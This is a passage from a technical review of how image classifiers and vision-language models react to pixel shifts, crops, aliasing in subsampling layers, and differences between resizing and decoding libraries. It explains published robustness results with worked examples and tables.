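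share of images whose output some shift can change ≤ 1 − ((m − 2Δ) ÷ (m + 2Δ))²

The proof works by counting crop positions. All the shifted versions of a picture together contain m + 2Δ positions along each side, and m − 2Δ of these appear in every version. If the best crop overall is among the shared ones, it is selected in every version. The shared fraction, (m − 2Δ) ÷ (m + 2Δ), is squared because the picture has two dimensions. For a 256-pixel image and 150-pixel crops, m is 107, and the output stays the same under every one-pixel shift for at least (105 ÷ 109)² ≈ 93% of images.

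In their main experiments, Shifman and Weiss cut 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel images, which guarantees 91% consistency. The measured consistency was higher because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label. The table shows results for the version with random numbers.

| Network | Accuracy, before → after | Label changed by some 1-pixel shift, before → after | Label changed by some shift of up to 9 pixels, before → after |
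|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.7% | 6.6% → 1.3% | 15.8% → 10.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% → 67.8% | 14.6% → 2.1% | 34.8% → 16.3% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% → 78.1% | 5.7% → 1.7% | 14.4% → 13.8% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 78.3% → 73.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 24.8% → 17.4% |

According to the abstract, the method lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. DINOv2's loss was close to that, but both ConvNeXt networks lost about five points. Some loss is expected because a 140-pixel crop covers only 39% of the area of a 224-pixel image. Larger crops would preserve accuracy but weaken the guarantee. With 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, Shifman and Weiss expect no loss compared with standard practice, but the guarantee from the formula is then only (31 ÷ 35)² ≈ 78%, while DINOv2 keeps its label for 93% of images without the method.

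The method works best for very small shifts. With shifts of nine pixels, the large ConvNeXt gained almost nothing. The proof also requires shifts by whole pixels, because otherwise the crops do not contain exactly the same numbers. Shifman and Weiss think that enlarging the image first could extend the method to fractions of a pixel, but they did not test this. The guarantee does not hold between two real photographs, because sensor noise alters every score a little.

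Other researchers change the network itself. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that modifying a convolutional network reduced its average accuracy loss under shifts on ImageNet from 0.09 to 0.05.

### Vision-language models

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested vision-language models on images shifted 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right. They also added black borders 4 to 16 pixels wide on all sides, or cropped the images by the same amount. Most of their results come from NaturalBench, a set of yes-or-no and two-choice questions. It pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model cannot do well without using the image.

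In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same shifts and crops to newer open models. They used SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, which avoids random variation in the wording of answers.

| Model | Question set | Answers changed by shifts | Images affected by at least one shift | Answers changed by padding or cropping | Images affected by at least one padding or crop |
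|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench | 8% | 19% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench | 7% | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench | 6.2% | 16.8% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | SEED-Bench | 9.7% | 22.9% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | SEED-Bench | 14.5% | 35.5% | 15.4% | 38.4% |

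GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash are closed models that run as online services, and both have newer successors. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only the first 560 NaturalBench images. With a sample that small, a figure of 19% is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the two models may be equally stable. The paper also reports that GPT-4o's answer changed on 93% of images under at least one of the 27 alterations, but nearly all of this comes from text written across the picture, such as "Answer 'Yes'", which has little to do with cameras.

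Variation between repeat runs is a bigger concern, because Rosenfeld and colleagues do not report how often the two services gave different answers when sent the same image twice. If a service changed 2% of its answers at random, eight repeats of an unshifted image would produce at least one different answer for 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% of images, not far below the 19% measured for GPT-4o. Several of the open models, which do not depend on a remote service, show similar figures, so the shifts probably explain much of the effect in the closed models too.

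Unstable answers are also less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. It was right 88% of the time on the 71% of questions where no image change altered its answer, but only about 56% of the time on the rest, which is close to guessing between two possible answers. Still, the model was sometimes confident both before and after a change. When asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, it switched from "yes" to "no" after a two-pixel shift, and its probabilities swung widely instead of staying near 50%.

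Most of these changes do not show up in a model's overall accuracy. Wani and colleagues found that, across 27,944 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B lost 694 correct answers and gained 618, so its accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points even though 6.2% of its answers changed. Their results varied little between four separate samples of 3,500 images. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than the smaller Gemma-3-4B but changed its answers more often.

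Some changed answers may be justified, since a shift can cut through an object at the edge, and a question about position may have a different answer afterwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shifts affected 31% of images with counting questions and 14% of those with questions about the scene as a whole. To address this possibility, Wani and colleagues tested blur and JPEG compression, which do not move anything. On 100 images, blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%. The model is therefore unstable even when every object stays in place, but these tests do not measure how many of the changes under shifts were justified.

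There appears to be no published test of small shifts or crops on a closed model from 2026. The closest work is *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which tested changes in brightness. They made each stored image about half a stop brighter or darker, in 15 variations, and asked physics questions that take several steps of reasoning. At least one variation changed the answer for 9.6% of inputs with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models, compared with 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B, both open models. Jung and colleagues confirmed only for open models that identical inputs give identical answers, so some of the changes in the closed models may again be noise from the service.

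In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine open vision-language models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur like that of textured glass lowered it by 8.1. These results cannot replace a test of shifts, because a model that stays accurate when brightness changes may still be sensitive to the position of objects in an image.

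### From a shifted file to a moving camera

How closely experiments on stored images match a moving camera depends on the type of shift.

Rosenfeld and colleagues and Wani and colleagues both used shifts that wrap around, so that the strip pushed out on the left reappears on the right. Cameras don't do this, and a network that is immune to wrap-around shifts can still be sensitive to ordinary crops. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, an alias-free network built to be immune to wrap-around shifts. With ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift still changed which picture AFC matched as most similar for 10% of images, and which label it assigned for 3%.

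Moving a crop is more realistic, but it is still an approximation. Take a camera with a 36 × 24 mm sensor and a 28 mm lens, and shrink its photograph until the short side has 256 pixels. Each pixel then covers 24 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.094 mm of the sensor, and the centre of the picture moves by one pixel when the camera turns by

0.094 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.0033 radians, or about 0.19°

A hand-held camera easily turns that far between two shots, but almost never by a whole number of pixels. The remaining fraction of a pixel changes nearly all the pixel values, whereas the whole-pixel shifts in the experiments above only moved them. Perspective adds another small difference, because when the centre of the picture moves by one pixel, the left and right edges of the central 224-pixel crop move by about 1.14 pixels.

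If the camera moves sideways instead of turning, no single shift of the stored image can reproduce the change. With the same lens, moving the camera 3.3 mm sideways shifts an object one metre away by one pixel, but a wall five metres away by only a fifth of a pixel, so the object moves against the wall and hides a slightly different part of it.

A new photograph also has new noise and may have a different exposure or focus. JPEG compression adds another difference because it works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Shifting a stored image moves the traces of these blocks along with the scene, whereas in a new photograph the blocks stay fixed in the frame when the scene shifts.

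Most of these omissions probably make stored-image tests too optimistic about a moving camera, because the classifier would have to withstand the omitted changes too. The choice of pictures may have the same effect. Shifman and Weiss used only ImageNet pictures in which the object stayed fully in view, and Azulay and Weiss found the most label changes in pictures unlike typical ImageNet photographs. Security cameras and robots take many pictures of this atypical kind because nobody frames the shots.

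## Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Designers of convolutional networks expected them to ignore small shifts. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima argued that his neocognitron, an ancestor of today's networks, would respond the same way to a pattern wherever it appeared, because all its layers were convolutional. He showed that its output stayed the same when he moved written characters around. Azulay and Weiss, who recount this history, looked for where this argument fails in modern networks. They found one cause in the networks' arithmetic and another in the training photographs.

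### Convolution and subsampling

A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels around each position, using the same weights everywhere. The result is a *feature map*, a grid of numbers in which a high value might indicate a vertical edge. If the picture moves three pixels to the right, so does the feature map. This remains true after layers that treat each value separately, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

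Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map over all positions (global average pooling). Moving the values doesn't change their average, so a network built only from these layers would give identical outputs for any picture and a shifted copy of it, whatever weights the network has learned. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (Sundaramoorthi and Wang, 2019) proves this for pictures on an unlimited background, where nothing crosses an edge.

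Real networks also subsample. A layer with a *stride* of 2 keeps every second value in each direction and discards three quarters of the values. This saves a lot of computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) reports that without subsampling, VGG, an older convolutional network, would need 4 times the computation in its second block of layers and 256 times in its fifth.

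A downsampling layer keeps values at fixed positions, so shifting the picture can change which values it keeps. For example, if a row of zeros has a single 1 at position 2 and the layer keeps only the even positions, the kept values add up to 1. If the 1 moves to position 3, they add up to 0. If the layer first blurs the row with the weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, the sum is 1/2 in both cases.

| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum of even positions |
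|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 at position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at position 2, blurred | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 at position 3, blurred | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A formula that follows from the analysis by Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, explains these sums. Let S be the sum of the whole row, and let A be the sum of the even positions minus the sum of the odd ones. Then

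sum of even positions = (S + A) ÷ 2

A one-pixel shift doesn't change S but reverses the sign of A. In the unblurred row, A goes from 1 to −1, so the result drops from 1 to 0. After blurring, A is 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so the shift doesn't change the result.

The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates between bright and dark at every pixel. Keeping only every second pixel makes this pattern look uniformly bright, or uniformly dark after a one-pixel shift. Zhang compares this effect, called aliasing, to the wheels in films that seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second.

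Shifts by an exact multiple of the stride don't affect the output, but the strides of successive layers multiply. InceptionResNetV2, one of the Keras networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, subsamples by a factor of 60 overall, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts. In the experiments in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, the accuracy of VGG-based networks with global average pooling peaks when the shift matches the stride and dips in between.

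### The sampling condition

Azulay and Weiss work out when subsampling is harmless. Let r(x) be the value of a feature map at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps. They call the feature *shiftable* if the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed set of interpolation weights. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, this interpolation is possible if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in r. To meet this condition with a stride of 2, the finest pattern in the feature map must repeat at most once every four positions.

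If a feature is shiftable, global pooling over the kept positions is invariant. The proof takes one line:

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The proof substitutes the definition of r(x), swaps the order of the two sums, and uses the fact that the interpolation weights around every kept position add up to the same constant K. The left side sums the complete feature map, so it doesn't change when the picture moves. The sum over the kept positions on the right therefore can't change either.

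Azulay and Weiss extend the result to scenes whose parts move by different amounts, as near and far objects do when a camera moves sideways. The extension requires each feature, and the area of the picture it depends on, to lie within a single moving part, and this requirement fails at the outline of an object.

The condition is very strict for deep layers. With a total factor of 60, the finest permitted pattern repeats every 120 pixels, or about two and a half times across InceptionResNetV2's 299-pixel input images. A feature that responds only when a dog's eye is in exactly the right place is far too sharp to meet it. In Azulay and Weiss's examples, the last feature maps of VGG16 are blurry, and their total stays roughly the same as the object moves. Those of ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 are sharper, and some respond at one position but not at all at another.

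To find where the network loses shift invariance, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the feature maps of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and the rate rose with depth. The early-layer classifiers are probably less accurate and have more near-ties between labels, which should make them less stable. The comparison may therefore understate how much stability the deeper layers lose.

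### How nonlinear layers restore fine detail

Blurring doesn't solve the problem when a ReLU follows, although it would in a network made only of convolutions. In the blurred rows of the table, the only nonzero value kept is 1/2 when the 1 is at position 2, and two values of 1/4 are kept when it is at position 3. If the next layer subtracts 3/8 from every value and then applies a ReLU, the sums differ again, with 1/8 for the first row and 0 for the second.

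The blur made the totals equal but not the individual values, and a nonlinear layer works on individual values. Azulay and Weiss construct a similar example with a wider blur, and another with a theoretically ideal blur.

A ReLU also cuts a smooth wave off at zero, leaving a sharp corner that contains arbitrarily fine detail. The next subsampling layer aliases that detail, even if an earlier blur had removed everything too fine to sample correctly. The damage depends on the network's learned weights, so blurring alone can't guarantee invariance.

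### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer has few subsampling layers, but the first is drastic. It cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which *Alias-Free ViT* points out is mathematically a convolution with a stride of 16. When the picture moves by one pixel, each patch loses a strip on one side and gains one on the other, and every remaining pixel is multiplied by a different weight. Depending on where the grid falls, the same picture can produce 16 × 16 = 256 different sets of patches. A blur strong enough to satisfy the sampling condition would erase any pattern that repeats more often than every 32 pixels, including most texture.

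Other components add to the problem. Many transformers attach a position code to each patch, so even a shift by exactly one patch changes the input to the next layer. Swin, a widely used design, also groups patches into windows and later merges neighbouring patches, both on fixed grids. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, measured how much each grid matters in a small Swin trained on CIFAR-10. Under wrap-around shifts, the original network kept the same label 83% of the time, compared with 100% for a version with all the grids repaired. When only the patch, window or merging grid was left unrepaired, the label stayed the same between 94.6% and 96.3% of the time.

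In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding (2023) reports that shifts of a few pixels reduced the accuracy of Twins, another multi-stage transformer, from 80.57% to 62.40%.

### Photographers' habits

A network can still learn to ignore shifts by training on randomly cropped images. Azulay and Weiss attribute this method's limited success to the difference between full and partial invariance. A *fully* invariant system gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a *partially* invariant one does so only for patterns like those in its training set. Partial invariance is enough to classify every training image correctly, so training doesn't require the network to become fully invariant.

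The extent of a classifier's partial invariance therefore depends on how varied its training pictures are. To measure how alike ImageNet's close-ups of Tibetan terriers are, Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand. The eyes clustered in one part of the frame, and the distance between a dog's two eyes was similar from picture to picture. Tests across ImageNet's other categories showed that objects there also strongly tended to appear at certain positions and sizes.

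The previous section's finding that atypical pictures are the most fragile supports this explanation. The rates were similar in all three networks in that experiment, as we would expect if the cause is the training pictures they shared. Networks are also less confident about atypical pictures, so near-ties between answers could explain part of the pattern, but confidence predicted stability less well than typicality did.

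In a more direct test, Chaman and Dokmanić trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on both upright and upside-down ones. The version trained on shifted pictures gave the same label after a wrap-around shift 97.8% of the time for upright pictures but only 84.9% for inverted ones. For a version with blurring, the rate fell from 98.2% to 89.2%. Their own design, which builds shift invariance into its arithmetic, stayed at 100%, although it classified inverted pictures as poorly as the others did.

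Training can undo some of the invariance that a designer builds in. Zhang let a network adjust the weights of its blur filters during training instead of keeping them fixed. Accuracy held steady, but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-point filter.

### Blurring before subsampling

Early convolutional networks reduced their feature maps by averaging neighbouring values, which is a mild blur. Later designers switched to *max-pooling*, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, because it gave better accuracy. It is also more sensitive to shifts. Zhang gives the example of a repeating row

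0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Taking the maximum of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

Zhang's fix splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding half the values. Blurring between the two steps changes the results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same sum. The method also works for convolutions with a stride.

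On ImageNet, a five-point blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Zhang compared two random crops of each picture, often more than a pixel apart, so these figures cannot be compared with the one-pixel rates in the previous section. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards information. ResNet-101, with twice as many layers, was only 0.6 points more consistent than ResNet-50.

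Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own one-pixel shifts. The label still changed about 15% of the time for small pictures inside a larger frame, and the rate reached 20% for the least typical pictures. This agrees with their argument that the ReLUs after each blur bring back fine detail.

### Choosing the grid to suit the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić keep the fine detail and change the sampling grid instead. With a stride of 2, a layer can keep either the even or the odd positions along each dimension, which gives four possible grids for an image. A standard layer always uses the same grid. In *adaptive polyphase sampling*, the layer sums the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. For a single 1 at position 2, it keeps the even positions, and if the 1 moves to position 3, it keeps the odd ones. The kept values are the same in both cases, so later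 nonlinear layers have no difference to amplify.

With wrap-around shifts on ImageNet, this raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. None of these networks had seen shifted pictures in training, which partly explains the low starting point. Consistency is 100% even before training. The only exceptions are ties between two grids, which affected at most 10 of 50,000 pictures in versions that also used blurring.

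Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to four vision transformers, choosing the patch grid and the window grid in a similar way. The modified networks processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, like Chaman and Dokmanić, also tested shifts that do not wrap around and found much smaller gains.

| Network | Test pictures | Consistency with wrap-around shifts, before → after | Consistency with ordinary shifts, before → after |
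|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 100% | 90.8% → 95.1% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 86.7% → 99.98% | 92.4% → 93.2% |
| SwinV2-T | ImageNet | 87.7% → 99.98% | 93.2% → 94.0% |
| CvT-13 | ImageNet | 86.9% → 100% | 92.8% → 93.4% |
| MViTv2-T | ImageNet | 90.0% → 100% | 93.9% → 94.1% |

In the four transformers, nearly all disagreements disappeared under wrap-around shifts, but only 3% to 12% did under ordinary shifts. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained each ImageNet model only once, so some of these small gains could be due to chance. For ResNet-18, Zhang's five-point blur matched the adaptive grid under ordinary shifts (95.1%), and combining the two reached 96.3%.

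### Alias-free networks

Adaptive grids also do little for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which produce new pixel values instead of moving the old ones. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) tested this in *Alias-Free Convnets* by shifting ImageNet pictures half a pixel. A small ConvNeXt gave the same label after the shift 92.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a version with adaptive grids.

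Their alternative removes aliasing from every layer, including the nonlinear ones. It replaces the usual nonlinear function with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, so the new detail has a known upper limit. A ReLU has no such limit. Each nonlinear layer then works in four steps:

1. Enlarge the feature map by a factor of 1.5 in each direction.
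2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all detail too fine for the original size.
4. Shrink the map back to that size.

The enlargement lets step 3 remove everything that aliasing has contaminated. Michaeli and colleagues also had to change how the network normalises its values, and this change caused most of the loss in accuracy.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, the main obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer relates each patch to all the others. The paper uses a variant that compares channels (separate feature maps) instead of positions. It compares two channels by multiplying their values at each position and summing the products over the whole picture. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same. The design also replaces the single jump to 16-pixel patches with several small convolutions, each with its own filter against aliasing. It keeps a conventional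 nonlinear function because polynomials reduced accuracy too much, so its invariance is close to perfect but not exact.

| | ConvNeXt, original → alias-free | XCiT-Small, original → alias-free |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% → 81.0% | 82.0% → 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.8% → 100% | 91.4% → 99.5% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.0% → 100% | 89.8% → 99.4% |
| Training time on eight graphics processors | 84 → 418 hours | 69 → 487 hours |

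In all these shifts, pixels pushed off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. The main drawback of the alias-free ConvNeXt is its computing time, which is 9.2 milliseconds per image instead of 1.4. Michaeli and colleagues expect that specialised code would narrow the gap.

Sundaramoorthi and Wang's method takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. They build their filters from smooth Gaussian curves and prove that a shift of s pixels changes the network's pooled features by at most C × |s|, where C is a constant. But C grows with the number of pixels in the feature map and the size of the weights, and the bound covers only the features, so it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

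### New content at the edge of the frame

The guarantees for adaptive grids and alias-free networks cover only wrap-around shifts, but a turning camera brings new content into the frame. Moving a 224 × 224 crop diagonally by one pixel replaces 447 of its 50,176 pixels, or 0.9%. The proof of invariance doesn't cover even this small change, because it relies on adding up the same values in a different order.

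Each convolution mixes neighbouring positions, so differences at the border spread further inwards with every layer. Chaman and Dokmanić note that these differences can destroy invariance even in a network without subsampling. In their method, new content can also switch the choice between two grids with nearly equal sums, which changes all the kept values at once.

Alias-free networks still help with ordinary crops, though estimates of the benefit vary. Shifman and Weiss found that the alias-free ConvNeXt changed its label for 12% of images under at least one shift of up to nine pixels, compared with 25% for an ordinary ConvNeXt of similar size. Michaeli and colleagues measured the share of images that a network labels correctly under every shift of up to ten pixels, and found that the alias-free design had an advantage of at most 2.9 percentage points. Their comparison is probably fairer,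 because they trained both networks the same way.

Michaeli and colleagues acknowledge that no design could guarantee the same answer for every camera movement, because the object may leave the frame. But they say wrap-around shifts are realistic for an object on a uniform background, such as a photograph of a retina surrounded by black, and for a 360° panorama, where turning the camera brings the left edge round to the right.

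For shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the guarantee also assumes that the camera has not introduced aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues argue that the lens prevents this, since it can't transmit detail finer than a limit set by its aperture, and some cameras add a filter in front of the sensor. But they concede that, because of nonlinear steps in the ISP, a shift in the scene may not produce a matching shift in the picture the classifier receives. Careless resizing can cause the same problem.

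### Changes in light

A perfectly shift-invariant network can still fail when the light changes, because the sampling theorem concerns where values lie in a picture, not how large they are. If the blurred row from earlier is not subsampled, the layer that subtracts 3/8 and applies a ReLU gives a total of 1/8 wherever the 1 lies. Halving the light lowers the blurred peak from 1/2 to 1/4, which is below 3/8, so the total becomes 0 at every position. Shift invariance also does not protect against colour casts, lost highlights or smoothing by an ISP's noise reduction, because these change pixel values without shifting the image.

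Zhang's results on ImageNet-P agree. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a stored picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The *flip rate* is how often the classifier's label changes between consecutive frames. Zhang compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had the five-point blur.

| Change between frames | Flip rate, ordinary | Flip rate, with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.9% | 3.8% |
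| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Motion blur | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The blur reliably helped with all of the ten kinds of change except brightness. The benefit for noise makes sense, since averaging neighbouring values cancels some of the noise. Brightening a stored picture is a mild test of lighting, because moving a real lamp also changes the shadows and reflections on the object.

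## Differences in resizing and decoding between training and use

Filters inside a network can't remove false patterns that resizing has already added to the image. Developers may also train a network with one software library and run it with another, for instance because a camera's chip doesn't support the first. The two libraries may prepare the same file differently.

### How resizing computes a pixel

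To compute a pixel of the small picture, a resizing method finds the matching position in the large one and takes a weighted average of the pixels nearby. The common methods treat rows and columns separately, so a single row is enough to explain them. If s is the distance from the matching position, measured in pixels, the weights are as follows:

- **Nearest-neighbour** copies the closest pixel and ignores the others.
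- **Bilinear** uses the weight 1 − |s| up to a distance of one pixel, and zero beyond it.
- **Bicubic** uses a curve that reaches two pixels in each direction and is slightly negative beyond the first. Its formula is (α + 2)|s|³ − (α + 3)|s|² + 1 up to one pixel and α(|s|³ − 5|s|² + 8|s| − 4) from one to two pixels.
- **Area** gives equal weight to every pixel that the new pixel covers.

Bilinear and bicubic resizing also require a width for the weighting curve. The library can stretch the curve in proportion to the shrinking factor, so that each average includes all the pixels being merged, or keep the width fixed. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) gives the weights that result from each choice.

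Take a row with a thin bright stripe at every third pixel (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on) and shrink it to half its length. The results repeat after three pixels:

| Method | Weights | First three pixels of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, taking the left pixel of each pair | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour, taking the right pixel | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Area | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
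| Bilinear, fixed width | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Bilinear, stretched | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.38 |
| Bicubic, fixed width (α = −0.5) | −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 0, 0.56, 0.56 |
| Bicubic, stretched (α = −0.5) | eight weights from −0.04 to 0.43 | 0.23, 0.39, 0.39 |

At half size, the stripes would have to repeat every 1.5 pixels, which is too fine for a row of pixels to represent. By the sampling theorem, the ideal result is an even grey of 1/3. The stretched methods come closest to this, while the others produce strong stripes at a spacing that isn't present in the scene.

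Fixed-width resizing gets worse the more the picture shrinks. At a factor of four, fixed-width bilinear uses only the middle two of every four pixels, so a row that repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 turns black, and the same row moved by two pixels turns white. Area and stretched bilinear give a grey of 0.5 in both cases. For odd factors, the fixed-width methods all copy only the middle pixel of each group.

### Why libraries disagree under the same name

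"Bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different pictures in different libraries. In the versions Parmar and colleagues tested, the Python library Pillow stretched the curve, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch kept it fixed by default. Libraries can also use different values of α, and −0.5, −0.75 and −1 are all common.

Even nearest-neighbour resizing is ambiguous, because the point in the original image that corresponds to a new pixel can fall exactly between two pixels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, shrank a 6 × 6 pixel black-and-white pattern to 3 × 3. Pillow's result was entirely black and OpenCV's was entirely white.

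A JPEG file stores each block of pixels as a sum of cosine waves. Decoders also differ because some add up these waves with a faster, less exact calculation.

Some chips also convert the picture to YUV, a video format that separates brightness from colour, and back, rounding every value to a whole number. With the formulas in *SysNoise* (2023), a pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200 becomes 137, 157 and 102 in YUV, and converting it back gives 99, 151 and 199. Many chips also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which adds larger errors along coloured edges.

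### Accuracy lost to mismatched software

Wang and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-S, by processing ImageNet pictures with three decoders and six resizers. They stored the resulting pixel values rather than new JPEG files so that saving could not add further differences. They also trained a separate ResNet-50 for each resizer and tested each network with all six. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent.

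| Resizer in training | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
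| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

(The published results for training with OpenCV bicubic are almost the same as those for Pillow bicubic, including a low score on OpenCV bicubic itself. This looks like a mix-up, so the table omits them.)

A network trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method lost 1.2 points on images resized with OpenCV's bilinear method and 4.5 points with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. A network trained on OpenCV's nearest-neighbour images lost only 1.3 points on Pillow's bilinear ones. A likely reason for this difference is that smoothly resized images contain few false patterns, so a network trained on them never learns to ignore such patterns.

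*SysNoise* extended the comparison to more than 20 models and more parts of the software. It trained classifiers on pictures prepared with Nvidia's DALI library, then tested them with a different decoder, resizer (up to 11 alternatives) or colour conversion.

Two further tests changed how the network itself ran. One stored its numbers as 8-bit integers, which many small chips require. The other changed the rounding in a pooling layer. In a ResNet, this layer receives a feature map 112 positions wide, and its output width is 55.5, rounded to a whole number, plus 1. Rounding down gives 56 positions and rounding up gives 57, so the wrong setting adds a row and column at the edge. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

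| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizer, average (worst) | Colour conversion | 8-bit integers | Pooling | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for tiny chips | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | 10.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.1% | 1.4 | 1.5 (2.4) | 0.1 | 0.8 | – | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| ViT-Base, a vision transformer | 84.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.9 | 1.1 | – | 2.9 |
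| Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer | 81.3% | 0.2 | 0.4 (1.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | – | 4.9 |

With all the differences combined, ResNet-50 fell below the smaller ResNet-34 (73.6%). Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 made almost no difference to any network. Colour conversion reduced accuracy more for the transformers than for the convolutional networks, and *SysNoise* doesn't explain why.

The decoder figures probably overstate the effect of decoding. ResNet-50 lost 0.98 points both on average over the replacement decoders and with the worst of them, so all of them caused about the same loss. The losses should vary if each decoder made its own errors. Wang and colleagues found that switching between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg changed the accuracy of 13 ready-made networks by at most 0.04 points, while DALI's images gave higher accuracy for all 13. The loss may therefore come from replacing all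 of DALI's preprocessing, including its resizing. However, a ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained on Pillow-decoded images lost 1.1 points with FFmpeg, which conflicts with their result for the ready-made networks.

All of these figures are drops in accuracy, so the share of pictures whose label changed is probably larger.

### Objects that look smaller in use than in training

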